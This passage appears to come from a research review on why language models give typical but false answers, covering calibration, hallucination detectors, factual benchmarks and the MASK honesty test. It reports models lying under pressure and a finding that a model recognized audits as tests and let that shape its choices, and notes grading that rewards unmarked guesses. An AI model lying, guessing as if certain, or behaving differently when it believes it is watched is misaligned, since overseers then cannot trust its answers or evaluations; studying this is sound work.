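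People's expectations and a model's also come from different sources. Someone who grew up in Alliance has met hundreds of people born there and would hardly find it a strange birthplace. A model's expectations depend on how often things appear in text, and people write about Chicago far more often than Alliance. What people often write about can differ from what is common in the world or in anyone's life.

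It is unclear whether models share people's advantage in remembering unusual things, which is not among the seven memory effects that Cao and colleagues tested. Training makes larger corrections for words the model gave a low probability, so one mention of Alliance should change the weights more than one mention of Chicago. But the model also starts further from the right answer. To match the human advantage, it would have to end up recalling the unusual birthplace better than a typical one mentioned equally often, and the evidence in earlier sections suggests that it recalls the unusual one worse.

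### One computation or one pattern of errors?

Psychologists call human memory reconstructive. Using the same word for models could mean that they perform the same computation as people, or only that they make similar mistakes.

Barman and colleagues take the stronger view, writing that "these results are not an analogy." They argue that brains and artificial systems both organize information by meaning and so confuse things with similar meanings. *GENESIS* (2025) gives some support by modeling human memory with a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images. When the network has little capacity for storing details, it relies more on regularities it learned earlier, which could explain why people's memories move toward the average of a category. If an artificial network is a good model of human memory, it is at least plausible that language models work in a similar way.

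However, Cao and colleagues point out that theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same memory errors. In one leading theory of human memory, the more locations go with an object, the weaker each link becomes. But in their experiment with objects and locations, GPT-4.1's evidence for real pairs stayed strong, and its errors came from growing evidence for false ones. This fits a rival theory, in which a pair seems familiar if its parts have appeared often. The model's mistakes resemble people's, but they don't show which theory is right for the model or for people.

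Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, suggests that models may get their human-like recall from human writing, because people write in ways that suit their own memory and models learn these patterns from the text. He gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" in its prompt. Like people, it recalled the first and last facts best, and other facts placed before the question interfered with recall more than meaningless filler did. His tests of Pythia models support his explanation. The advantage for the last facts was missing in the smallest model and depended on training in the others, so the design of the network alone doesn't produce it. GPT-4.1 showed no advantage for any position in Cao and colleagues' 12-word lists, although that test was easy enough for it to get everything right.

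The evidence so far supports only the weaker meaning. People and models both sometimes have to answer from incomplete information, and relying on what is typical is a good strategy for almost any system in that position. They should therefore make similar errors even if their mechanisms have nothing in common.

This limits which findings from psychology apply to models. Steyvers and Hemmer point out that expectations improve accuracy overall but cause errors about exceptions. That should also hold for models, because it depends only on how often the expected answer is right. Techniques that rely on remembering an occasion, such as asking a witness to picture the room again, have no obvious equivalent for a fact stored in a model's weights. The closest is recreating the passage in which the model learned the fact, but someone has to supply that passage.

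## Can confidence reveal that an answer is typical rather than true?

Suppose 1,000 people have surnames ending in "-kov", and 900 of them were born in Russia. A model with no other information about them answers "Russia" every time, with 90% confidence. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about all 100 exceptions, with the same 90% confidence.

People often use confidence by ignoring any answer below a set threshold. Here, a threshold of 90% or less keeps all 100 wrong answers, and a higher one discards them along with all 900 right answers.

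A typical answer is less misleading when the model gives it with low confidence. A model that answers "Chicago" with 12% confidence for every unknown basketball player is usually wrong, but its low confidence shows that the answer is unreliable. Confidence does not reveal the errors when the typical answer is nearly always right, because the model then has good reason to be confident and cannot distinguish the exceptions from the typical cases.

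### Calibration within groups

Some exceptions have a visible sign, such as an English first name. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people have English first names, and only 120 of those 200 were born in Russia, compared with 780 of the other 800. The model's 90% confidence is correct on average across all 1,000 people, but it is too high for those with English first names, 60% of whom were born in Russia, and too low for the rest, 97.5% of whom were.

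A model that took first names into account could give each group its own confidence. A 90% threshold would then remove 80 of the 100 wrong answers, along with 120 right ones. The model would still be wrong about the other 20 exceptions, and its confidence in those answers would rise to 97.5%. A group containing only the exceptions would solve the problem, but nobody could identify its members without already knowing where they were born.

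Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measure what the average hides. They start from the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and split it into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

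Calibration loss is the mismatch between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Grouping loss comes from giving the same confidence to answers that have different chances of being right. The rest would remain even with the best possible confidence. In the "-kov" example, the Brier score is 0.09 and the calibration loss is zero, but the grouping loss is

$$0.2 \times (0.9-0.6)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.975-0.9)^2 = 0.0225,$$

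so a quarter of the error is avoidable even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

Chen and colleagues asked Mistral 7B when 5,000 people were born, and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence matched accuracy closely. The match was worse for people with few Wikipedia pages linking to them, and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of only 0.0021, out of a Brier score of 0.114. This estimate is a lower bound, and because it averages over everyone, it can be small even when confidence matches accuracy poorly for a few groups.

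Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Such a model can still be perfectly calibrated on average.

Confidence calibrated by topic can still be wrong for some kinds of answers within a topic. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a system that predicts whether Qwen3 8B's answers are right, which they had already calibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% when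 it had not. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

This could expose some typical answers, since reasoning that weighs several cities suggests that the model is guessing. It would not help when the default is so strong that the model never mentions an alternative.

### Making a surname pattern stronger

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built a version of the surname problem in which they could control the strength of the pattern. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined the attribute tied to it. Otherwise, a program picked the attribute at random. They trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 different wordings for each person.

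To test detection, they asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of invented people who differed from them only in their middle names. Detectors then had to distinguish the answers about the people in the training text from those about the invented people. Some detectors used the model's probabilities, such as how likely each word of the answer was. Others used the model's internal activity, including linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity.

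Wang and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Some detectors did well when $\rho$ was 0, but performance fell across the methods as $\rho$ rose, and most did badly when $\rho$ was 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

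The arithmetic of fallback explains part of this. If there are $K$ possible cities, the best probability for the surname's usual city, for someone the model has never seen, is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

With 200 cities, that is 0.5% when $\rho$ is 0 and about 90% when $\rho$ is 0.9. For a person the model has memorized, its probability should be close to 100% in both cases, so the gap shrinks from over 99 points to about 10. Even the smaller gap would give a perfect AUROC if every known person scored 99% and every unknown person scored 90%. The detectors' failure therefore suggests that the two sets of scores overlapped. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a trained network can be too confident about people it has never seen.

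Calling these answers hallucinations is slightly misleading, because the new people have no true birthplace. If they had been real people from the same population, guessing their birthplace from their surname would have been right at least 90% of the time when $\rho$ was 0.9. The test shows detectors struggle to tell a remembered fact from a strong guess, which is a different problem from telling truth from falsehood.

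The same caution applies to the paper's theorem. For a simplified model called kernel regression, Wang and colleagues prove that a model can memorize its training data and still be confident about new cases wherever a pattern is strong, so no fixed confidence threshold catches those answers. Their setting resembles the "-kov" example but has fewer exceptions. The strong pattern holds 99% of the time, so nearly all the confident answers are right.

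Wang and colleagues also trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the surname pattern grew stronger, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known ones. Larger models did no better. The models gave hardly any false answers about known people; almost all the lost accuracy came from declining to answer. They seem to have had trouble distinguishing known people from unknown ones, which would explain both the unwarranted answers and the unwarranted refusals.

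### The same test on real questions

Nobody can set $\rho$ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute. They put questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, and took the most common of ten answers to each. They then measured how often the things named in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

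$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention at least one}}$$

The models stated more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently when this overlap was higher. Wang and colleagues also ran the detectors for the two smaller models. The detectors did worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest-overlap group.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the model's answer and 0.0099 with the correct one. The model's answer is typical because a computing society is a good guess for a computer scientist.

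However, overlap is an imperfect measure of misleading patterns. Dante and Florence share many articles because Dante was born there. Answers with high overlap are often right, so a model should be more confident in them. Wang and colleagues' confidence averages appear to include both right and wrong answers, which would explain some of the increase. The detector results are better evidence because they compare right and wrong answers with similar overlap.

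### What internal signals can detect

Whether a probe works seems to depend on where the error came from. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which separates errors that draw on associations with the subject from those that don't, tested detectors on each kind. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Errors from associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.69 | 0.93 |
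| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The paper's explanation is that a model's internal activity reflects whether it is recalling something, regardless of whether that thing is true. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a strong association between the two, which also produces many right answers about him. The same difficulty arose when Llama was trained to decline questions. After training on 1,000 errors that didn't come from associations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on 1,000 errors that did, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to association errors. The first training also made it decline 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly.

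Most mistakes about obscure people should be the kind that probes catch, because few of them come from strong associations. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were errors without a strong association, 5% were right, and only 1% were errors from associations. Among the most-viewed subjects, 14% were errors from associations. Errors without a strong association also came with probability spread over many possible answers, as one would expect of a weak default like Chicago.

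The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp, though. An error counted as coming from an association only if hiding the subject's name changed the model's output more than it did for the average right answer. A guess based on a moderately informative surname could be counted as either kind.

*SpanUQ* (2026) also suggests that internal signals still work for less famous people. Its method for estimating uncertainty from the internal activity of Qwen3 14B scored an AUROC of 0.937 on biographies of people with under 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, compared with 0.953 for people with over 100,000. But someone with nearly 10,000 views a month isn't very obscure, and the comparison doesn't separate errors that follow typical patterns from other errors.

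A detector's good result can also obscure what it is responding to. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested seven detectors that rely on uncertainty. On average, they gave their highest scores to replies in which the model expressed uncertainty, which readers can already see, and lower scores to two kinds of actual hallucination.

### When every sample gives the same answer

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This works badly for strong defaults but well for weak ones, since a model that gives Chicago a probability of 12% will usually name several different cities.

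The usual settings make this worse. Programs often draw answers at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares the odds between them. If "Russia" has a probability of 90% and another country has 10%, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the model outputs "Russia" 98.8% of the time. Fifteen samples will then all be "Russia" about 83% of the time, compared with 21% at the model's original probabilities.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this temperature in *Too Consistent to Detect* to study consistent errors, in which all 15 samples matched the model's top answer in meaning. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much less common as the models grew, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the bigger models' errors therefore passed the agreement test.

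They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The low scores for consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, because there is no disagreement to measure when every sample agrees. The probe results are more informative, since nothing in the definition guarantees that probes will fail on consistent errors. Probes trained on the same set of questions scored 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 for consistent ones, so they were weaker on consistent errors but still useful.

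Tan and colleagues do not establish that these errors are typical answers, and one of their results suggests otherwise. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. If both models were falling back on patterns common to most training text, they would probably share more errors. But the Llama model is five times as large and may have known many of the answers.

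The low overlap makes a second model useful as a check. When Tan and colleagues combined a probe of the original model with a probe of another model given the same answer, the AUROC for consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model would presumably help less in the "-kov" example, because any well-trained model would have learned the same pattern.

Drawing more samples may not reveal the true answer either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined errors that models made with at least 95% confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. The first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42 among all possible first tokens in Mistral 7B, and 16 in a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. If the confidence applies to the first token, all other tokens share at most 5% of the probability, so the one ranked 16th can have no more than $0.05/15$, or about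 0.33%. It would take at least 300 samples, on average, to see it once. By contrast, the faint memory of Alliance in the earlier example would have shown up in one sample out of ten.

### Popular errors and confidence

Information from outside a model might reveal a strong default that the model's own signals can't. Ni and colleagues found that wrong birthplaces lean toward famous cities. They also tested whether models are more confident in popular errors. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens and examined each measure of popularity while holding the others constant.

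For wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, but from −0.10 to 0.04 for basketball players. The fame of the answer itself correlated clearly and positively with confidence for the five open models' errors about films, but little or not at all for errors about players.

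Ni and colleagues suggest that the relationship disappears for players because there is too little variation to measure it. Most of the wrong cities are famous, and very few articles mention both a player and a city. This is plausible, but it means that fame doesn't predict confidence for the errors that lean most clearly toward famous answers. The models were still overconfident about players. ChatGPT's average confidence was 79%, but it got 35% of the birthplaces right. Averaging over tokens probably accounts for some of the gap.

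A model's confidence often doesn't fall when its accuracy does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend products and say how confident they were. For Amazon users interested in the most popular products, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations existed in the catalog, compared with 28.2% for users interested in the least popular. Claude's share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average confidence barely changed. Discarding the low-confidence recommendations lowered the share of nonexistent products by at most 1.65 percentage points, and typically by almost nothing.

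Abdallah and colleagues report a larger gap in their multiple-choice tests. Confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Much of that fall occurred because some of the tests deliberately included popular wrong answers. In ordinary questions, a popular option is often right.

### Correcting confidence with popularity

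Ni and colleagues then used popularity to correct the models' confidence. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's original confidence and one or more measures of popularity. To judge the result, they used expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

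Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number. With all the popularity measures, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%.

Popularity deserves little of the credit for the lower ECE, as a comparison in the same paper makes clear:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Standard correction (isotonic regression), no popularity | 0.038 | 0.837 |
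| Neural network, no popularity | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Neural network with number of shared articles | 0.050 | 0.877 |

The models were far too confident overall, and rescaling their confidence fixes most of that. Rescaling leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged, so it can't help identify the wrong ones. Popularity improves the order, as the higher AUROC shows. ECE doesn't reflect this improvement because it uses only the average within each bin. In the "-kov" example, ECE is zero from the start.

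The improvement was also smallest where typical errors are most common. Ni and colleagues used confidence to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether each answer was right, then measured how often that judgment was correct. Adding all the popularity measures raised the share of correct judgments from 82% to 91% for films and from 81% to 88% for songs, but only from 69% to 72% for players.

A correction like this will probably lower confidence in some answers that are true but rare. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 50% confidence, and 50 are right. Suppose also that 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones appear in several articles with their subjects. A correction based on shared articles would give those answers 80% confidence and the others 20%, which is perfectly calibrated for both groups. But 10 right answers would drop from 50% to 20%, and 10 wrong ones would rise to 80%.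 If the basketball player Kowalczyk and his birthplace, Alliance, appear together in only one article, confidence in "Alliance" would drop, while confidence in the wrong answer "Tulsa", where he spent his career, would rise.

The effect of the answer's own fame is less predictable. For players, ChatGPT's wrong answers were more famous than its right ones, so a correction could lower confidence in famous cities, which would favor Alliance. Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were less famous than its right ones (a median of 149 Wikipedia language editions, compared with 191), so the same method could raise confidence in famous cities instead.

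Ni and colleagues don't report how the correction affects right answers that are rare. A direct check would take all the answers that appear with their subjects in few articles, compare corrected confidence with accuracy in that group, and count how many right answers fall below a given threshold. Corrected confidence could match accuracy in that group even if the threshold excluded most of the rare facts that the model had recalled.

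### Fewer errors from a worse-calibrated model

The minimum error rate for facts seen once in training applies only to calibrated models, so better calibration doesn't always reduce errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tested this on small language models as well as on the word-sequence models described earlier. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned the language models on invented biographies and varied the share that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. When that share was smaller, the models learned faster and made fewer false statements.

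Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. Using training data in which about 28% of the biographies appeared once, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each in the last stage of training. This cut the rate of false statements by about 40% in the model T5-Small. But in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%.

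Calibration here compares the probability that a model will write a whole statement with how common that statement is in the data. It doesn't measure how sure the model is of a particular answer. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by shifting probability toward facts the model has learned well, so a model writing freely can make fewer errors by writing about those facts more often. When they asked T5-Small for specific details instead, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving slowly. Someone who asks where Kowalczyk was born has already chosen the subject, so the model can't avoid an error by writing about someone it knows better.

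## Is a typical but false answer dishonest, and how should honesty tests treat it?

A model that can't recall where Kowalczyk was born could answer "I don't know." If it writes "He was born in Chicago" instead, the statement is false, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what information the model had.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate when its beliefs are true, and honest when its statements match its beliefs. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends someone to accept that statement as true. A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something false.

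The sentence about Chicago could come from a guess, a recall failure or a lie, and a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which. In a guess, the model never stored Kowalczyk's birthplace and names a common birthplace for players without saying that it is guessing. In a recall failure, it stored "Alliance" but can't produce it, and writes "Chicago" instead. In a lie, it answers "Alliance" whenever someone asks plainly, but writes "Chicago" in a press release for a Chicago museum that wants a local hero.

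### Does an unmarked guess misrepresent certainty?

The press release is dishonest under almost any definition, but the guess is harder to judge. We don't usually call a quiz contestant a liar for saying "Chicago" on a hunch, because contestants are expected to guess. A model prompted with "Answer with a single short phrase" is in much the same position, and it has no better answer that it could have given instead.

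On the other hand, a flat statement usually implies that the speaker knows. Some prompts make this explicit. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, they told it to respond only if it knew, and it still gave three different dates. Under that instruction, giving any date amounts to claiming to know it. Stating an answer that the model itself considers unlikely is worse. If it gives Chicago a probability of 12%, then by its own estimate the statement "Chicago" is 88% likely to be false, so making it is close to asserting something the model believes is untrue.

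The complaint seems fair when the model is prompted for knowledge and unfair when it is prompted for a best guess. It also depends on the model having some usable sign that it is guessing. The model probably has one for weak defaults like Chicago, since probes of a model's internal activity are good at catching such errors, though they are much worse at catching errors like Tulsa.

A wrong answer that comes from a strong default is a different case, because it is still honest. Suppose a model answers "Russia" for people whose surnames end in "-kov" and is right 90% of the time. In every practical sense, it believes its answer, even when that answer is wrong. At most, it slightly overstates its certainty by leaving out "probably".

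In a recall failure, the stored fact does not reach the answer, so the model is no more dishonest than if it had never learned the fact. A model that could have recalled the fact with more effort is like a person who answers off the top of their head, which is careless but not deceitful. GPT-5, for example, recovered more than half of its unrecalled rare facts on WikiProfile when it could think first. The model can still be criticized for stating the answer without expressing uncertainty, just as it could be for a guess.

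### What factual benchmarks measure

Some tests of factual knowledge take points off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search and are instructed to answer only if confident. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and a partly correct answer or a refusal scores zero. The net score is the total as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

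Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it didn't answer. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. In the original tests, the rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%, so they got about 49% and 22% of all questions wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, GPT-5 was right on 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on 42%. A reader therefore had about the same reason to trust an answer from either model, though Haiku answered fewer questions.

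Models have improved much since then. The best of the 36 models in the original tests, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 update. The updated test is harder, since Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that most models could answer, which lowered scores by 2 points on average.

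The leading models get there in very different ways. In this table, the published figures for each model determine the rest:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but it guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. OpenAI's newest models also tend to guess, with hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 4%.

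None of these figures measures how often a model is dishonest. A wrong answer loses a point whether the model guessed, failed to recall the fact or sincerely relied on an outdated source. Wrong answers are somewhat relevant to honesty because the model was told to answer only if confident, so answering implies confidence. But the instruction, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, sets no threshold for confidence. With equal rewards and penalties, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will miss out on points by declining questions it would probably get right.

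Other benchmarks narrow down the possible causes of an error. Wikipedia must support every answer in the parametric part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), so the model has probably seen the fact in training. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to be a recall failure than it would be if the fact came from an obscure manual. The model may still not have encoded the fact, since the smallest Gemma model had encoded only 14% of the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) addresses mistakes in the answer key, which can make a correctly recalled rare fact look like a hallucination. Its 1,000 questions were cleaned up from the 4,326 in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), some of which had wrong reference answers.

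The way researchers choose questions also affects how often typical answers are correct. Both FACTS and AA-Omniscience keep questions that are hard for current models. A model often gets an obscure subject right by giving the typical answer, so filtering out easy questions removes many subjects for whom that answer is true and leaves the exceptions. The resulting set is good for finding errors but can't show how often typical answers mislead people in ordinary use.

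### Asking first, then applying pressure

MASK is designed to catch lies. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. Ren and colleagues record the model's response to this prompt. They also ask about the proposition three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they compare its belief with its response under pressure.

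A false guess or recall failure therefore doesn't count as a lie. In the original results for ten leading models, the rate of lying ranged from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy tests can't replace honesty tests.

Later models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page that reproduces figures from Anthropic, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Ren and colleagues calculate honesty as 100% minus the share of lies, so a model gets full credit for evading the question or having no consistent belief. No model in their main comparison openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so at least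 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses must have been neither lies nor honest statements. If Anthropic scored its models the same way, the 95.4% rate means that Mythos Preview rarely lied, but doesn't show how often it openly stated its belief.

A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. For example, it could easily refuse to write a press release if the request looked like a trap. According to cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found internal activity suggesting that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of its behavioral audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These audits are separate from MASK, and cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behavior.

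### Is a consistent answer a belief?

Like other checks that rely on agreement between samples, asking three times catches weak defaults but not strong ones. A model that gives "Chicago" a 12% probability will say it all three times only about once in 600 attempts, so the test will usually record no belief. If the program always takes the most probable answer, even this guess will look like a belief.

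When a model has a strong default answer like "Russia", its answers are consistent only because of the surname. Indirect questions may not help, because a model that infers a Russian birthplace from a name can also infer that the person probably spoke Russian as a child.

Whether a model knows a fact or has inferred it from a typical pattern matters less for detecting lies than it might seem. Someone who infers from a surname that a stranger is Russian believes it, and would be lying if they told a reporter otherwise. But a test is mistaken if it treats a model's consistent answer as knowledge about the person when the model may only have inferred it.

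Recall failures can cause a more serious mistake. Suppose a model answers "Russia" to three short neutral questions about where a man was born, but he was born in Riga. The longer pressure prompt mentions his family and first employer, which helps the model recall Riga. If it then writes "Riga", the test will record a lie, even though the model has only remembered the right answer. This should be rare in MASK itself, because the prompts push toward a false answer and the more capable models get over 70% of the neutral questions right. A version of MASK about obscure people would have to guard against it.

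### How ordinary grading rewards guessing

Many models still guess when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues blame how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. In their example, a model that always guesses ranks higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure.

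They checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The same four researchers state their argument in the title of an article for the journal *Nature*, which Georgia Tech announced as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

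Adding more hallucination tests won't be enough, they argue, while the best-known tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose changing those tests so that each question states its penalty. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average score is

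$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Here is what the two kinds of default would score:

| Stated threshold | Penalty for a mistake | "Chicago" at 12% | "Russia" at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.76 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.52 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.80 | 0 |

Even a mild penalty for wrong answers makes guessing "Chicago" a mistake. But no threshold below 90% discourages answering "Russia", which will still be wrong for all the exceptions. Stated penalties therefore address guesses that aren't marked as guesses, but do nothing about a strong typical answer that is false.

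When the penalty for a wrong answer is secret, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the penalty the grader chose. Stating the threshold also makes it possible for one model to do best at every threshold, by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking for a confidence figure. The check would need to cover typical and atypical subjects separately, since a model can be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident about the exceptions.

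The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing it explains. Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed in reinforcement learning experiments that a model learns to guess or decline depending on the score for declining, so the mechanism is real. But the leading developers all face the same public leaderboards, and their models' hallucination rates still range from 4% to about 69%, so their own training choices must matter too.

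Artificial Analysis has gone part of the way by including AA-Omniscience in its headline Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. These weights probably don't favor guessing, even though accuracy counts for more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 4 wrong, and declines 36. If it guesses on 10 of those 36 and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, which adds 0.5 points to the index. Its hallucination rate also rises, from 10% (4 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't get right) to 26% (9 out of 35). If the second component is simply 100% minus that rate, this subtracts about 0.8 points. The larger problem is the other 85% of the index, which includes coding and science tasks where a failed attempt scores zero, the same as declining.

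### A test with matched pairs

None of these tests would show whether "Chicago" was a guess, a recall failure or a lie. A test that could distinguish these would start with pairs of equally obscure players with similar names, one from Chicago and one from somewhere unusual. The answer key would list everything that was ever true of each player, for the reason Feng's Medicaid study showed.

The pairs alone already reveal something that an ordinary accuracy score hides. Suppose a model recalls a share $k$ of the birthplaces in both groups and otherwise guesses the typical answer with probability $g$. Its accuracy is then

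$$\text{typical subjects} = k + (1-k)g, \qquad \text{atypical subjects} = k.$$

If a model gets 72% of the typical subjects right and 30% of the atypical ones, then $k$, the share of facts it recalls, is 30%, and $g$, the share of its guesses about typical subjects that are right, is 60%. More than half of its correct answers about typical subjects are then lucky guesses. This assumes equal recall in both groups, which is doubtful, because the model's tendency to answer "Chicago" reinforces a faint memory of "Chicago" but can override a faint memory of "Alliance".

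Testers can look for such faint memories by sampling repeatedly. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) uses the share of correct answers among repeated attempts to judge whether a model has learned a fact. That works for atypical subjects, but a model that always answers "Chicago" would appear to have learned the birthplace of every Chicago-born player. A tester can correct for this by asking the same question about an invented player with a similar name. If the model gives "Alliance" 10% of the time for Kowalczyk and 0.3% of the time for the invented player, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 samples is 88% for Kowalczyk and 6% for the invented player.

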